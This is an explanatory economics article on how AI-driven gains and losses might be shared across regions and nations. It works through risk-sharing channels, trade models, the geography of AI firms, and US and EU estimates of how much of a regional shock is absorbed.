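# Sharing AI Economic Gains and Losses Across Regions and Nations

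## How a region's gains and losses reach its residents

Risk sharing is any arrangement by which people elsewhere bear part of a gain or loss that falls on one place. Economists have mostly studied it for ordinary economic swings, such as a bad year for oil in Texas. Artificial intelligence raises the same problem on a larger scale, because the companies that sell the leading AI systems are mostly based in the United States and China, while the technology can cut wages, exports and tax revenue anywhere. In October 2026 Kristalina Georgieva, head of the International Monetary Fund (IMF), warned that the AI boom could widen global inequality by leaving some nations behind, according to The Jakarta Post's *AI 'widening economic inequality', IMF boss warns* (2026). IMF economists Cerutti, Garcia Pascual and colleagues (2025) had already made a rough estimate, in *The Global Impact of AI*, that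 AI could raise growth in advanced economies by more than twice as much as in low-income countries. If AI makes a few companies and countries much richer, how would any of that income, or any of the losses, reach people elsewhere?

### From output to consumption

Statisticians trace a country's income in stages. Gross domestic product (GDP) is the value of what the country produces, whoever receives the income. Gross national income (GNI) adds what residents receive from abroad and subtracts what foreigners receive from inside the country. Adding transfers from abroad and subtracting transfers sent abroad gives disposable income. Households and governments consume most of that and save the rest.

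*International risk sharing and European monetary unification* (Sørensen and Yosha, 1998) sets out, for rich countries, how a shock can be absorbed at each stage between output and consumption. Cross-border ownership can absorb it between output and national income. If a factory's profits collapse and its owners live abroad, the loss falls abroad, while residents who hold foreign shares keep receiving foreign dividends. Economists call this the capital channel. Public budgets can absorb it between national and disposable income, because a central government or an international fund collects less from the affected place and pays more into it. Saving is the last buffer. Households draw on their deposits, companies pay out a larger part of their profits, and governments borrow. Saving need not move money across a border, since a country can also keep up its consumption for a while by investing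 less at home.

Ireland shows how far a region's output can exceed its residents' income. Sectors dominated by multinational companies produced half of the country's value added in 2025, and much of the profit belonged to owners abroad. Output was €602 billion and gross national income (GNI) was €430 billion, according to *GNI\* and De-Globalised Results* from Ireland's Central Statistics Office (CSO). The office also publishes a "modified" GNI, which excludes the income of companies that have only moved their legal headquarters to Ireland, as well as depreciation on leased aircraft and imported intellectual property. That figure was €334 billion, or 55% of output. Output grew by 8.0% in real terms and personal spending by 2.6%, according to the CSO's *Key Findings* (2026); GNI grew by 0.9% and modified GNI by 4.7%. Foreign owners who collect most of the profit in a boom also absorb most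 of the fall in profit in a slump.

Asdrubali, Sorensen and Yosha (1996), in *Channels of Interstate Risk Sharing*, turned the chain into a measurement. With D for disposable income and C for consumption, output is by definition

GDP = (GDP/GNI) × (GNI/D) × (D/C) × C

Take the growth rate of each term, compare places within the same year, and see how much of a one-point difference in output growth turns up in each of the four. The answers add up to one:

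β(capital) + β(transfers) + β(saving) + β(uncushioned) = 1

The last of these is the uncushioned share, the fraction of a relative output shock that reaches residents' consumption. The other three make up the cushioned share. Any of the three can be negative. For instance, if a booming region's contributions to a common budget rise less than its output does, that stage adds to the shock. The shares compare places in the same year, so they exclude shocks that hit every place equally. An AI slump that cut wages by the same percentage in every country would not register, and no arrangement between countries could spread it.

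These numbers are measured against full risk sharing. Sørensen and Yosha derive this benchmark from a model in which countries can trade claims on every possible future before they know which one will occur. Each country then consumes a fixed fraction of world consumption, however its own output changes. That fraction depends on how much the country expected to produce, relative to the world, when it made the trades. Full risk sharing therefore does not make countries equal, and a poor country stays poor, but other countries share its unexpected losses.

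### Two regions

Suppose two regions of equal size, A and B, each normally produce 100 per resident. Output per resident then rises to 110 in A and falls to 90 in B. If nobody saves and the regions share nothing, A's residents each consume 110 and B's 90.

Now let people own part of each other's companies. Suppose that profits take 8 of every 10 by which output changes and wages take 2, and that half of all shares in both regions sit in a common fund that belongs equally to everyone. A's companies earn 8 more, of which 4 go to the fund. B's companies earn 8 less, which costs the fund 4, so its payout does not change. A's residents keep 2 in extra wages and 4 in extra profit on the shares they hold at home, and consume 106. B's residents consume 94. A formula from Gervais and Hosseini (2022), in *Risk Sharing across U.S. States and EU Countries*, gives the same result:

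residents' income ≈ (1 − φ) × own output + φ × average output

Here φ is the part of capital income that people hold in common, multiplied by the part of an output change that goes to profits: 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4. (The full formula has a second term, for wages that do not depend on the local economy, which is zero in this example.)

Suppose instead that nobody owns anything across the border, but a common budget transfers a quarter of the income gap from the richer region to the poorer. The gap is 20, so the budget transfers 5, and consumption is 105 and 95. With both arrangements, ownership first narrows the gap to 12, and the budget then transfers 3.

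| Arrangement | A consumes | B consumes | Uncushioned share |
|---|---|---|---|
| No sharing | 110 | 90 | 100% |
| Half of all shares held in common | 106 | 94 | 60% |
| Transfer of a quarter of the gap | 105 | 95 | 50% |
| Both | 103 | 97 | 30% |

In the last row, ownership absorbs 4 of the 10 and the budget absorbs 3, so the shares in the notation above are 0.4 + 0.3 + 0 + 0.3 = 1.

The symmetry of the example makes ownership look more effective than it may be, though. Suppose A's gain is all profit, because a successful AI company is based there, and B's loss is all wages, because its call centres have closed. The common fund still collects 5 of A's extra 10, and B's residents get half of that. But nobody outside B has a share in B's wages, so the fund takes on none of the loss. A ends up with 107.5 and B with 92.5. If B's residents have no stake in the fund, the result is 110 and 90,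 as if there were no fund. The budget transfer doesn't depend on where the gap came from, so it still gives 105 and 95.

### Insurance and redistribution

That same transfer is insurance if the regions agree to it before anyone knows who will gain, and redistribution if they decide on it afterwards.

Before the shock, when two regions are equally likely to win, each has an even chance of ending up with 110 or 90. If they agree that the winner will hand over 10, both are certain to get 100. Each region expects to pay as often as it receives, so neither has to charge the other anything, and any region that dislikes risk will sign. If news arrives before they sign that A has a 90% chance of winning, A can expect 108 on average and B 92. A will then sign only if B also pays it 8 whatever happens, which leaves A with a certain 108 and B with a certain 92. The contract removes the remaining risk,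 but the news has already cost B 8, and no insurer will cover that loss any more. Once A is certain to win, there is nothing left to insure, and whatever A hands over is redistribution.

Korinek and Stiglitz (2017), in *Artificial Intelligence and Its Implications for Income Distribution and Unemployment*, argue that workers would have had to buy insurance against losses from AI long ago, when the prospect was remote and the premium low. Today the premium would be large because the possibility is so real. They add that the early premium might not have been small either, since insurance against very large losses can be expensive even when they are unlikely. By the time anyone could describe AI precisely enough to write it into a contract, its probability may already have been above zero. People also do not live long enough to sign contracts across generations. Innovators know more about the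 odds than the workers they would be insuring, and an innovator who had signed away all the winnings would have little reason to innovate.

Korinek and Stiglitz conclude that a perfect market would have sold insurance against these losses, so a government that compensates the losers brings the economy closer to what such a market would have done. In their view, people who call this interference are considering it only after the winners have learned that they won. The weakness of this argument is that the winners never agreed to the deal and can ask why it should bind them. Within a country, a legislature can answer that question by majority vote, but countries share no such legislature. Korinek and Stiglitz's argument is also about workers and innovators, so it applies to nations only by analogy.

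*Federal Fiscal Constitutions* (Persson and Tabellini 1996) examines how hard it is to separate insurance from redistribution in practice. Its model also has two equal regions with opposite shocks. The common policy has two instruments: a share of the income gap that moves between the regions, and a lump sum that one region pays the other in good and bad years alike. When both are available, voters everywhere agree that the first should provide full insurance and disagree only about the second. Real schemes usually lack the lump sum, because they work by formula and federal constitutions tend to require equal treatment of residents. The first instrument then has to both insure and redistribute, and the region with the better prospects wants less of it. If the two regional governments bargain, and each can go it alone if they fail to agree, they settle on too little insurance, and the more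 their prospects differ, the less they settle on. A union-wide vote on a common social insurance system instead produces too much insurance, because voters with risky incomes in both regions vote together. Countries that negotiate over AI income are in the same situation as the bargaining governments.

### Temporary and lasting shocks

Borrowing can substitute for insurance against a temporary loss, but not a permanent one. Suppose B's output falls from 100 to 90 for one year, A gains 10 that year, and loans carry no interest. B can borrow 9 from A and consume 99, then repay 1 a year for the next nine years, still consuming 99. The loan does nearly as much for B as full insurance would. But if B's output stays at 90 permanently, a loan only moves the loss from one year to another, because B must repay it out of 90.

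*Intra- and International Risk-Sharing in the Short Run and the Long Run* (Becker and Hoffmann, 2003) treats temporary and lasting shocks as different kinds of risk. People can deal with a temporary loss after it has happened. To protect themselves against a lasting loss, they need to have already bought claims whose payout depends on how things turn out, such as company shares. Becker and Hoffmann estimate that US states share about half of their lasting risk in this way, while rich countries share practically none of theirs. It is still unclear which kind of shock AI will be, and the answer may differ from place to place. A boom in building data centres may fade within a few years, while a town that has lost its main trade to software has less reason to expect that trade to return.

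Lasting shocks also strain transfers between regions. Fidrmuc (2015), in *Political economy of fiscal unions*, models two regions that share a budget and may each leave. If their shocks are opposite and temporary, each region pays in some years and receives in others, so both have a reason to stay. If the shocks are opposite and permanent, the same region always pays, and a union that both wanted at the outset can break up. Fidrmuc applies this to Czechoslovakia, where the economic reforms of 1990–91 hit Slovakia harder than the Czech Republic. Output per head fell by 20% in Slovakia and 12% in the Czech Republic over 1991–92, and unemployment in 1992 was 11.8% and 2.6% respectively. The country split in 1993. Slovakia pushed for the break even though it was poorer. Fidrmuc's explanation is that Slovak voters wanted more redistribution than the larger Czech electorate would support, and were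 willing to give up the transfer to get it. He grants that nationalism and culture matter a great deal in secessions, so the case is consistent with the model but doesn't prove it.

Werning and Farhi (2012), in *Fiscal Unions*, find that members of a currency union gain more from a common budget when their shocks are more asymmetric and more persistent. This is compatible with Fidrmuc's result, which concerns whether members would still vote for sharing once they know who pays. Together, the two results imply that sharing is both most valuable and hardest to sustain when shocks are lasting.

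### Regions and nations

Regions of one country usually share a budget, a currency and a legal system, but nations usually do not. Much of the best evidence on risk sharing comes from US states, which share all three, so it may not hold for risk sharing between nations such as the United States and Kenya.

A shared budget moves money between regions even without an explicit regional transfer. Alesina and Perotti (1998), in *Economic Risk and Political Risk in Fiscal Unions*, point out that any programme that redistributes from rich to poor individuals also redistributes from lucky to unlucky regions. They add that regions with different luck want different tax rates, which makes the rate uncertain, and that this can outweigh the benefit. No income tax or unemployment benefit spans the world. Sørensen and Yosha found that even among European Community members in the 1980s, international transfers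 did much less to share gains and losses than the federal budget does among US states.

The legal system affects whether owners can enforce their claims. A shareholder in Ohio can enforce a claim on a Californian company in courts that both must obey, while a shareholder in Nairobi depends on the goodwill of a foreign state. Becker and Hoffmann suspect that contracts whose payouts depend on events that are costly to verify are hard to enforce, especially between countries, and that this partly explains why countries insure so little against lasting shocks.

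However, a nation with its own currency can let it fall in value when its exports collapse, while a region inside a currency union cannot. For that reason, Stempel (2021), in *Risk Sharing Heterogeneity in the United States*, considers the other buffers essential for such regions. A weaker currency makes a nation's exports cheaper and its imports more expensive, which helps the industries in trouble and spreads the loss over the whole population, though it brings in no income from outside. AI may make this tool less effective too. Cerutti and colleagues expect exchange rates to play a smaller role in adjustment because much of AI's effect on productivity falls on services that countries do not trade.

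## Where AI income is earned and where losses fall

Most companies that produce AI are headquartered in the United States or China. Rishabh and Shreeti (2026), in *The geography of AI firms*, counted 1,246 such companies in 32 economies for the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), which serves the world's central banks. Nearly 700 are American and around 250 are Chinese. The euro area has 59, Israel 42, the United Kingdom 40, Japan 26, and India and Canada 22 each. Rishabh and Shreeti started from a commercial database, used a language model to separate companies that produce AI from those that only use it, and checked the results by hand. They left out companies worth less than $500 million, so the count misses small start-ups.

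The AI industry has five layers: computing hardware such as chips and servers, cloud infrastructure, data tools, AI models, and the applications built on them. American companies hold substantial value in several layers, and Chinese companies do so to a lesser extent. Most other economies depend on one layer. In Taiwan, South Korea and Japan, most of the value of AI companies is in hardware. In India it is in cloud and IT services, and in the euro area, Canada and Israel it is in applications. A country that makes chips can do well whichever company has the best model, but it is fully exposed to any slump in data-centre construction.

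Taiwan has the largest AI sector relative to its economy. Its AI companies were worth more than twice its annual output in 2025, while American ones were worth about as much as US output and South Korean ones about half of South Korea's. These ratios compare the value of whole companies, including parts that have little to do with AI, with one year's output. They also count each company in the country where it is headquartered, which may not be where it books its profits or where its shareholders live.

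Concentration is greater still among the largest companies. *Global giants in the AI supply chain* (Frost, Rishabh and Shreeti, 2026) lists the 20 most valuable AI companies. Thirteen are American, three are Chinese, two are South Korean, and the other two are the Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC and ASML, a Dutch maker of chipmaking machines. The seven largest are all American, and together they are worth more than twice as much as the other 13. The largest American companies have also spread across the supply chain, from an average of two of its five layers in the early 2000s to three or four now. The listed American giants recently took part in nearly 70% of all investment deals involving companies that develop AI models.

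American and Chinese AI companies also invest mostly at home. Rishabh and Shreeti found that between 2010 and 2025, American AI companies made 64% of their investment deals in the United States, and Chinese ones made 74% of theirs in China. The Chinese figure is more striking because only about a fifth of the companies in the database are Chinese. More than half are American, so even an investor with no preference for any country would make many American deals. AI companies from everywhere except China also invest heavily in American companies. The percentages count deals, not dollars, so a few very large foreign investments could mean that a different share of the money stays at home. Still, they suggest that when AI companies reinvest their earnings, the money mostly goes to places that already have an AI industry.

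### How AI changes a country's income

The profits of AI companies go to their shareholders, so where the shareholders live matters more than where the companies have their headquarters. When a country buys AI from abroad, licence and usage fees count as imported services and reduce the country's recorded output. If a foreign company sells through a local subsidiary instead, the subsidiary's profit counts towards the country's output but not its national income, as in Ireland.

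Exports of chips and equipment spread part of the AI boom to countries that own few AI models. Frost and colleagues put AI-related investment at about 4.9% of American output in 2025. Part of that money buys processors from TSMC and memory chips from South Korea's SK Hynix. In South Korea, where most AI companies make hardware, these companies accounted for 26% of all capital spending by listed companies in 2024, according to Rishabh and Shreeti.

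In *The Jagged Global Economy*, Murugan (2026) combined estimates of how much of each occupation's work AI could do with employment data for 141 countries. Workers in high-income countries are substantially more exposed because more of them work in offices and sales, and workers in Europe and Central Asia are 50% more exposed than those in sub-Saharan Africa. High exposure can lower or raise wages, depending on whether AI replaces workers or makes them more productive. Losses can also cross borders through remittances. Tajikistan's own workforce has below-average exposure, but money sent home from Russia equals 37% of the country's output. Tajikistan's exposure rises above the average when Russia's is included.

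The remaining effects come through trade. AI can make imports cheaper, so a country's income buys more, and it can take customers away from the country's service exports. A country that exports call-centre services may experience both.

### Falling prices as insurance

Cheaper imports could in principle spread AI's gains across countries even if nobody owned foreign assets. In *Commodity Trade and International Risk Sharing* (1989; published in the *Journal of Monetary Economics* in 1991), Cole and Obstfeld worked out when that happens.

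Suppose country A makes only AI services and country B makes only food. Households in both spend half their income on each product, whatever the prices. At first each country produces 100 units, the two products cost the same, and each country consumes 50 units of each. Then A's output doubles to 200. World spending on the two products remains equal, so the price of AI services in terms of food halves. A sells twice as much at half the price, and B's food buys twice as many AI services. Each country now consumes 100 units of AI services and 50 of food. B shares equally in the gains from A's growth without holding any shares or receiving a transfer.

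Write X for A's output, Y for B's, and θ for the share of spending that goes on A's product. The price of B's product in terms of A's is then

p = ((1 − θ)/θ) × (X/Y)

and A always consumes a fraction θ of both products, while B consumes 1 − θ. Each country's fraction of world consumption never changes, which is what full risk sharing requires. Prices do the work before companies pay out any income, so the capital channel and public budgets have nothing left to cushion.

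Cole and Obstfeld call this a "knife-edge" result. It depends on households keeping their spending shares fixed, and it weakens as products become easier to substitute for each other. Suppose B sells bookkeeping instead of food, and customers can replace some of it with AI. When A's output doubles, the price of AI services falls by less, because buyers switch to them from bookkeeping. With the more general demand formula that Cole and Obstfeld use in their simulations, the gains in total consumption are as follows.

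| How easily buyers switch between the products | A's gain | B's gain |
|---|---|---|
| Spending shares stay fixed (elasticity 1) | 41% | 41% |
| Buyers switch fairly easily (elasticity 2) | 71% | 21% |
| The products are perfect substitutes | 100% | 0% |

B never loses in this table, because A only expands the product it already exported. B can do worse when both countries make the same product. Cole and Obstfeld add a third product that both produce, and a rise in A's output of it cuts B's share of world consumption. *International Risk-Sharing and Commodity Prices*, a later Vanderbilt University paper that extends the model to many countries, reaches the related conclusion that prices insure a country against shocks to a product, but not against shocks to one country among several that make it. If AI makes one software exporter more productive, the world price of software does not compensate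 the others.

Cole and Obstfeld also simulated economies that depart from the special case. They matched fluctuations in output growth to American data for 1968–1987 and found that a ban on holding foreign assets would cost a country no more than about 0.15% of output a year. This small loss comes from ordinary business cycles. A lasting boom in one country and a lasting decline in another would be a much larger shock than any in their data.

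### When AI replaces what a country sells

Korinek and Stiglitz (2021), in *Artificial Intelligence, Globalization, and Strategies for Economic Development*, show how a technology that makes the world richer can make a whole country poorer. In their model, a developing country exports simple goods made by cheap labour, and producers elsewhere combine them with capital, which includes skills. With K for capital and L for labour, world output and the wage are

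Y = K^α × L^(1−α)

w = (1 − α) × Y/L

The wage is also the price that the country gets for its exports. Automation raises α, the share of production that capital does. This increases output, which pushes the wage up, but reduces labour's share of that output, which pushes the wage down. If the world has two units of capital per unit of labour and α goes from 0.4 to 0.5, output rises by 7% and the wage falls by 11%, so a country with only labour to sell loses 11% of its income.

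The wage rises instead if capital is abundant enough, which in this example means more than about 6.2 units per unit of labour. Higher returns also encourage owners to add capital over time, and if capital and labour are the only inputs, workers end up better off in the long run. But if production also needs something scarce, such as land or minerals, workers can be permanently worse off. Korinek and Stiglitz apply the same reasoning to AI that saves natural resources, which could leave oil exporters with less income to buy food.

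Korinek and Stiglitz doubt that the winning countries would compensate the losing ones, because governments care mainly about their own citizens. Their model shows that such losses are possible, but not how likely they are. They think China has changed enough to be among the winners.

### Putting numbers on trade

Filippucci, Gal and colleagues (2026), in *AI Meets Trade*, put both cheaper imports and tougher competition into one model for the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), whose members are mostly rich countries. They first estimate how much AI will raise productivity in each sector of each country over ten years:

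sector's gain = gain per task × share of tasks AI can help with × rise in adoption

Filippucci and colleagues use experiments with AI tools to estimate a productivity gain of 30% per task. If AI can help with half of a sector's tasks and adoption rises by 40 percentage points, the sector's productivity rises by 0.3 × 0.5 × 0.4 = 6%. The sector gains range from about 1% in farming and fishing to over 10% in finance and IT. They then enter these gains into a model of world trade with 76 economies and 45 sectors in each. In the model, a more productive sector charges less, its customers at home and abroad benefit, and workers move between sectors as sales shift.

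The three scenarios differ in how fast companies adopt AI. The slow scenario also assumes that AI can help with fewer tasks. The table shows how much AI raises growth in real income per head, a measure that accounts for import and export prices.

| Scenario | Adoption follows the path of | Lowest gain in the OECD (points a year) | Highest gain in the OECD (points a year) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | Electricity | 0.03 | 0.4 |
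| Central | Computers and the internet | 0.1 | 0.95 |
| Fast | Mobile phones | 0.2 | 1.2 |

Over ten years, the central range implies income gains of about 1% in the country that gains least and 10% in the country that gains most. Mexico and Colombia are near the bottom, and Luxembourg, Switzerland and the United States are near the top. The ranking doesn't simply follow wealth. If India and China adopt AI quickly, they gain 0.4 to 1 percentage point a year, more than many rich countries.

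Foreign adoption of AI accounts for up to about half of the gain in several Central and Eastern European countries, and a larger share in some Latin American ones, because it makes their imports cheaper. But in the model, a country gains little if it doesn't adopt AI itself. Filippucci and colleagues ran the model once for each country, assuming that it did not adopt AI while all the others did. The median OECD country then gained only about 0.03 points a year. It still benefited from cheaper imports, but its exporters lost customers to more productive rivals, and its own producers lost sales to imports.

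Lost competitiveness does the most harm to countries that sell what AI does best. The United Kingdom, with its large financial sector, and Israel, with its IT services, each lose about 0.2 points a year, roughly a quarter of their gain in the central scenario. Commodity exporters such as Norway and Australia also lose heavily, since buyers can easily switch to another supplier. These figures are projections and don't draw on any evidence from trade data that AI has already reduced service exports. Each run also assumes that only one country falls behind, so the results don't show what would happen if a whole region did.

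The model leaves out much of what the earlier parts of the chain from output to consumption depend on. In it, nobody owns foreign companies or becomes unemployed, and AI producers earn no profit. Filippucci and colleagues defend leaving out profit by arguing that competition among AI producers should pass the gains on to users through low prices, unless strong and persistent monopolies emerge.

### When AI companies keep the gains

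A company without serious rivals doesn't have to lower its price when its costs fall. It can keep the difference as profit, and then its foreign customers don't get the insurance that Cole and Obstfeld described. AI rents are the profits AI companies make above the normal return on their investment, and nobody knows how large they will be. Frost and colleagues describe fierce competition among today's giants, but also cite research in which innovative industries start with intense competition and become concentrated after many companies leave.

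Wossnig (2026), in *Simulating a Post-Automation Economy*, examines what happens if the rents are large and go abroad. The simulation follows 2,000 households, a company sector, a government and a foreign owner of AI for 600 periods. Robots gradually take over routine work, and AI takes over most office work. The foreign owner charges a licence fee of a quarter of the value that office work adds, equal to about 13% of the country's output in every period. The owner uses that income to buy shares in local companies, and by the end it owns around 70% of the country's capital.

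The country pays for its AI by reducing its net international investment position, which is what its residents own abroad minus what foreigners own in the country. The loss then compounds because the new foreign owners also collect the dividends. If local residents own the AI instead, ownership doesn't move abroad, but inequality at home is higher. The Gini coefficient of wealth, which is 0 when everyone has the same amount and 1 when one person has everything, is about 0.60 instead of 0.54.

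The 70% foreign ownership share depends on how the foreign owner uses its rent. In the basic version, the country trades no goods with the rest of the world, so the owner can spend its rent only on local assets. When Wossnig lets the owner take all the rent as goods, it ends up owning nothing, but local investment shrinks and output falls to roughly 70–75% of its level in the basic version. Wossnig considers an even split between buying assets and taking goods plausible. If the rent grows as the economy automates, foreign ownership rises to between 82% and 99%.

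Wossnig based the assumed size of the rent in a mature AI market on the mark-ups of dominant American companies. When the paper appeared in June 2026, the leading AI labs were still making losses. Wossnig also cites a critic of AI taxes who estimates that the price of AI usage is falling roughly two-hundredfold a year. If competition keeps pushing prices down that fast, the rents may never reach the level the simulation assumes, and more of the gain will go to users, wherever they live.

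### How wide the gap could become

Economists who have estimated the gap between countries mostly expect richer ones to gain more from AI, but they disagree about how much more. Cerutti and colleagues used a forecasting model to estimate that AI's effect on growth would be more than twice as large in advanced economies as in low-income ones. *Artificial intelligence and growth in advanced and emerging economies* (Gambacorta, Kharroubi and colleagues, 2025) looks for the effect in actual growth between 2022 and 2023. Across 56 economies, industries that can make more use of AI grew faster in countries that were better prepared for it, as measured by an IMF index of infrastructure, skills, innovation and regulation. From this pattern, the paper estimates that AI added 0.6 percentage points more to growth in the average advanced economy than in the country with the smallest effect. The figure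 for emerging economies was about a third lower.

This evidence covers one year, early in the spread of generative AI. Gambacorta and colleagues assumed that each industry is as exposed to AI everywhere as it is in the United States. A country with good digital infrastructure may also have fast-growing finance and IT industries for reasons unrelated to AI. The IMF and BIS estimates point in the same direction, but their sizes are not directly comparable because the IMF estimate covers the next decade and the BIS estimate a single year.

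The gap would be narrow if AI did little for anyone. Gambacorta and colleagues report one of the lowest estimates, by the economist Daron Acemoglu, that AI will add only 0.07% a year to American productivity over a decade. But such low estimates, like the OECD's 30% per task, are based on what earlier AI tools could do, and today's tools are much more capable.

Poorer countries could gain more from AI if they catch up quickly. Filippucci and colleagues found that if every country adopted AI as widely as the United States, even those that gain least would see their productivity growth rise by about 0.7 percentage points a year instead of about 0.1. Companies might also learn to use AI by importing from heavy users of it. Mexico's gain triples if this effect is strong, but the increases are much smaller when the effect is based on how patented ideas have spread in the past. Murugan's figures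 are also somewhat reassuring, because countries where fewer people do office work have fewer office jobs to lose.

Countries that fall behind in AI could lose income outright, but only if AI replaces what they export, as in Korinek and Stiglitz's model, or foreign owners keep most of the gains, as in Wossnig's. Trade restrictions could make the losses worse. In *Global Reallocation of Capital in the Era of Geo-Economic Fragmentation* (2026), economies that lag in AI lose 4 to 8.8 times as much welfare from geopolitical barriers as the leaders do. The OECD estimates make an outright loss look less likely for most rich and middle-income countries over the next ten years, since even the median non-adopter gains slightly. They are weaker evidence about the poorest countries, for which Filippucci and colleagues present no results, and about a world in which AI companies have lasting market power.

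Korinek and Stiglitz warn that developing countries may no longer be able to grow as East Asia did, by exporting manufactured goods made with low-wage labour. They suggest that these countries use AI to raise productivity in farming and services, and adapt technology so that it employs more people. Public spending on schools and infrastructure would create jobs now and help workers use digital tools later. They also recommend taxing the winners, but many poor countries have little capacity to redistribute, so they call for international rules on tax, competition, patents and data too. They argue that the authorities in an AI company's home country have too little incentive to keep its markets competitive for customers abroad.

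## How much of a regional shock is absorbed

Economists can only project how far AI will push countries' outputs apart, but they know a good deal about how people's spending changes when ordinary events push regions' outputs apart. Asdrubali and colleagues measured this for US states between 1963 and 1990, and many later studies of American and European regions follow their method. By recent estimates, about 15% of a relative output shock reached consumption in a US state during the 2010s, and about 61% in an EU country.

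### One state, step by step

The method starts from the identity that splits a region's output into GDP/GNI, GNI/D, D/C and C, where D is disposable income and C is consumption. Logarithms turn this product into a sum, and a small change in a logarithm is almost the same as a percentage change. A region's output growth therefore equals the growth of the four terms added together:

Δlog GDP = Δlog(GDP/GNI) + Δlog(GNI/D) + Δlog(D/C) + Δlog C

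Economists then subtract average growth for the whole country or the whole EU from each term. The difference is how much faster or slower than average the region grew that year.

Suppose that output, income and consumption per resident all grow by 3% nationally. In one state, a big factory closes and output per resident falls by 1%, so the state's output growth is 4 percentage points below the national rate.

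| Per resident | State's growth | Country's growth | Gap (points) | Absorbed since the row above | Share of the shock |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Output | −1.0% | 3.0% | −4.0 | | |
| Income | 1.0% | 3.0% | −2.0 | 2.0 | 50% |
| Disposable income | 1.4% | 3.0% | −1.6 | 0.4 | 10% |
| Consumption | 2.0% | 3.0% | −1.0 | 0.6 | 15% |

Owners in other regions, the federal budget and saving each absorb part of the loss. Residents' consumption still falls 1 point behind, which is the 25% of the loss that is not absorbed.

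One state in one year proves little, since its residents may have bought fewer cars for reasons that have nothing to do with the factory. Researchers therefore take every state and every year, plot the amount absorbed at each step against the output gap, and fit a straight line. The slope of the line is the share absorbed at that step:

β(step) = Σ(output gap × amount absorbed) / Σ(output gap)²

The uncushioned share is calculated from the consumption gap instead of the amount absorbed. The four amounts always add up to the output gap, so the four slopes add up to one.

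The formula weights each state's share by the square of its shock, so large shocks count most and a single region with an extreme year can move the estimate for the whole group. Suppose the country has only two other states. One outgrew the average by 3 points, and its consumption growth beat the average by 1.5. The other outgrew the average by 1 point, but its consumption growth lagged by 0.5. The uncushioned share is then (4 × 1 + 3 × 1.5 − 1 × 0.5) / (16 + 9 + 1) = 31%, whereas a simple average of the three states' own shares (25%, 50% and −50%) would be 8%.

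There were no national-income accounts for individual states, so Asdrubali and colleagues built their own for the original study. There were no official figures for consumption by state either, so they used retail sales as a stand-in. Asdrubali, Sorensen and Yosha (2018), in *Channels of Interstate Risk Sharing, United States, 1963-2000*, later released 67 spreadsheets of material on the state accounts, with separate files for federal tobacco, telephone and highway taxes.

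### Full insurance and the correlation puzzle

Under full insurance the uncushioned share is zero. Consumption in the state with the closed factory would have grown by 3%, like everyone else's, however badly its own output did. Sørensen and Yosha use this benchmark without asking whether people saved sensibly given the insurance they had. A large uncushioned share is compatible with sensible saving, because someone who expects a loss of income to last has good reason to cut spending straight away.

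Under full insurance, each country always consumes a fixed fraction of world consumption, so consumption growth should have a correlation of 1 across countries. Even partial insurance should make consumption more closely correlated across countries than output. But when Sørensen and Yosha compared the annual growth of rich countries with that of the United States for 1960–1993, the average correlation was 0.40 for output and 0.41 for consumption. Economists call this the international consumption correlation puzzle.

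The puzzle is greater among American states. From 1963 to 1990, the average state's correlation with the national figure was 0.75 for output, 0.83 for income and 0.84 for disposable income, as expected if ownership and the federal budget spread shocks across states. The correlation for consumption was 0.54, and a lack of insurance alone cannot explain why it was lower than for output.

Sørensen and Yosha accept the economists Stockman and Tesar's explanation that tastes differ across places and change over time. A region may spend heavily one year because of a hard winter or a fashion for new kitchens, so its consumption can drift from the national average even if everyone is fully insured against income losses. Sørensen and Yosha argue that such changes in taste make the estimated slopes less precise but do not bias them, because taste affects only the outcome variable in the regression.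 This holds as long as tastes are unrelated to local output. If a spending spree increases orders for local shops and builders, output and consumption rise together, and the estimated uncushioned share is too high. Using retail sales to measure consumption may also have lowered the American correlation.

### American states

Asdrubali and colleagues found that capital markets absorbed 39% of a shock to a state's output, the federal government 13%, and credit markets (their name for the saving step) 23%. The remaining 25% reached consumption. Gervais and Hosseini extended the estimates to 2022 and applied the same steps to the 27 EU countries. The shares below are percentages, and a negative share means that the step made the shock larger.

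| Regions and period | Capital channel | Public budgets | Saving | Uncushioned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US states, 1985–1995 | 66 | 8 | 4 | 21 |
| US states, 1996–2007 | 65 | 7 | −15 | 43 |
| US states, 2010–2019 | 42 | 7 | 36 | 15 |
| EU countries, 1995–2007 | −1 | 1 | −14 | 115 |
| EU countries, 2010–2019 | 3 | −1 | 37 | 61 |

From 1985 to 2022, 22% of a shock went uncushioned in the United States, close to the original estimate of 25%. Gervais and Hosseini get similar figures when they use only the years with direct consumption data (24%) or give populous states more weight (26%). The federal budget's contribution has been small and steady, while that of saving has been erratic and accounts for most of the fall in the uncushioned share, from 43% before the financial crisis to 15% after it. The capital channel shrank by about a third over the same time but remained the largest.

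Gervais and Hosseini prefer to end their sample in 2019. Extending it to 2022 lowers the uncushioned share in the United States to 7%, but the standard error is 15 points, so the estimate is not very informative. Lockdowns hit states' output unevenly in 2020 and 2021 while the federal government sent money to households and companies everywhere, which probably distorts the result.

### European countries

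An uncushioned share of 115% means that European consumption moved more than output. If a country's output grew 4 points faster than the EU average between 1995 and 2007, its consumption typically grew 4.6 points faster. The figure would have been 100% if there had been no sharing and everyone had consumed a constant fraction of local output. It was higher because households, companies and governments together saved a smaller part of their income in countries that were pulling ahead and a larger part in countries that were falling behind. People who expect a boom to continue may reasonably spend some of the future gains in advance, and before the euro crisis lenders were willing to finance them. Gervais and Hosseini conclude that credit was amplifying shocks, but their standard error is 10 points, so the figure may not differ from 100%.

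Saving made shocks worse in the United States too in those years, by about the same amount. American consumption was better protected only because the capital channel had already absorbed 65% of the shock.

After the crisis, saving absorbed over a third of a shock in both the United States and the EU. The share left uncushioned in 2010–2019 was still 46 percentage points higher in the EU. The capital channel, which works mainly through company profits and barely exists between EU countries, accounts for 39 of those points and public budgets for 8, while saving narrows the gap by 1. European regions that belong to one country can absorb much more. In Germany before unification, the government sector alone absorbed about half of a shock to a state's output, according to Hepp and von Hagen in *Interstate Risk Sharing in Germany 1970-2006*.

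Two differences in the data complicate the transatlantic comparison. Gervais and Hosseini's American consumption figures include spending by state and local governments, but their European figures cover only households. If public services stay steady while households cut back, this makes Europe look worse at absorbing shocks. The American capital channel also includes profits that companies retain, which the European accounts count as saving. To address the same problem, Sørensen and Yosha had recalculated European figures for 1981–1990 using American definitions. The capital channel then absorbed 8% of a shock in six European Community countries and 48% in US states, so the difference in definitions does not account for the gap.

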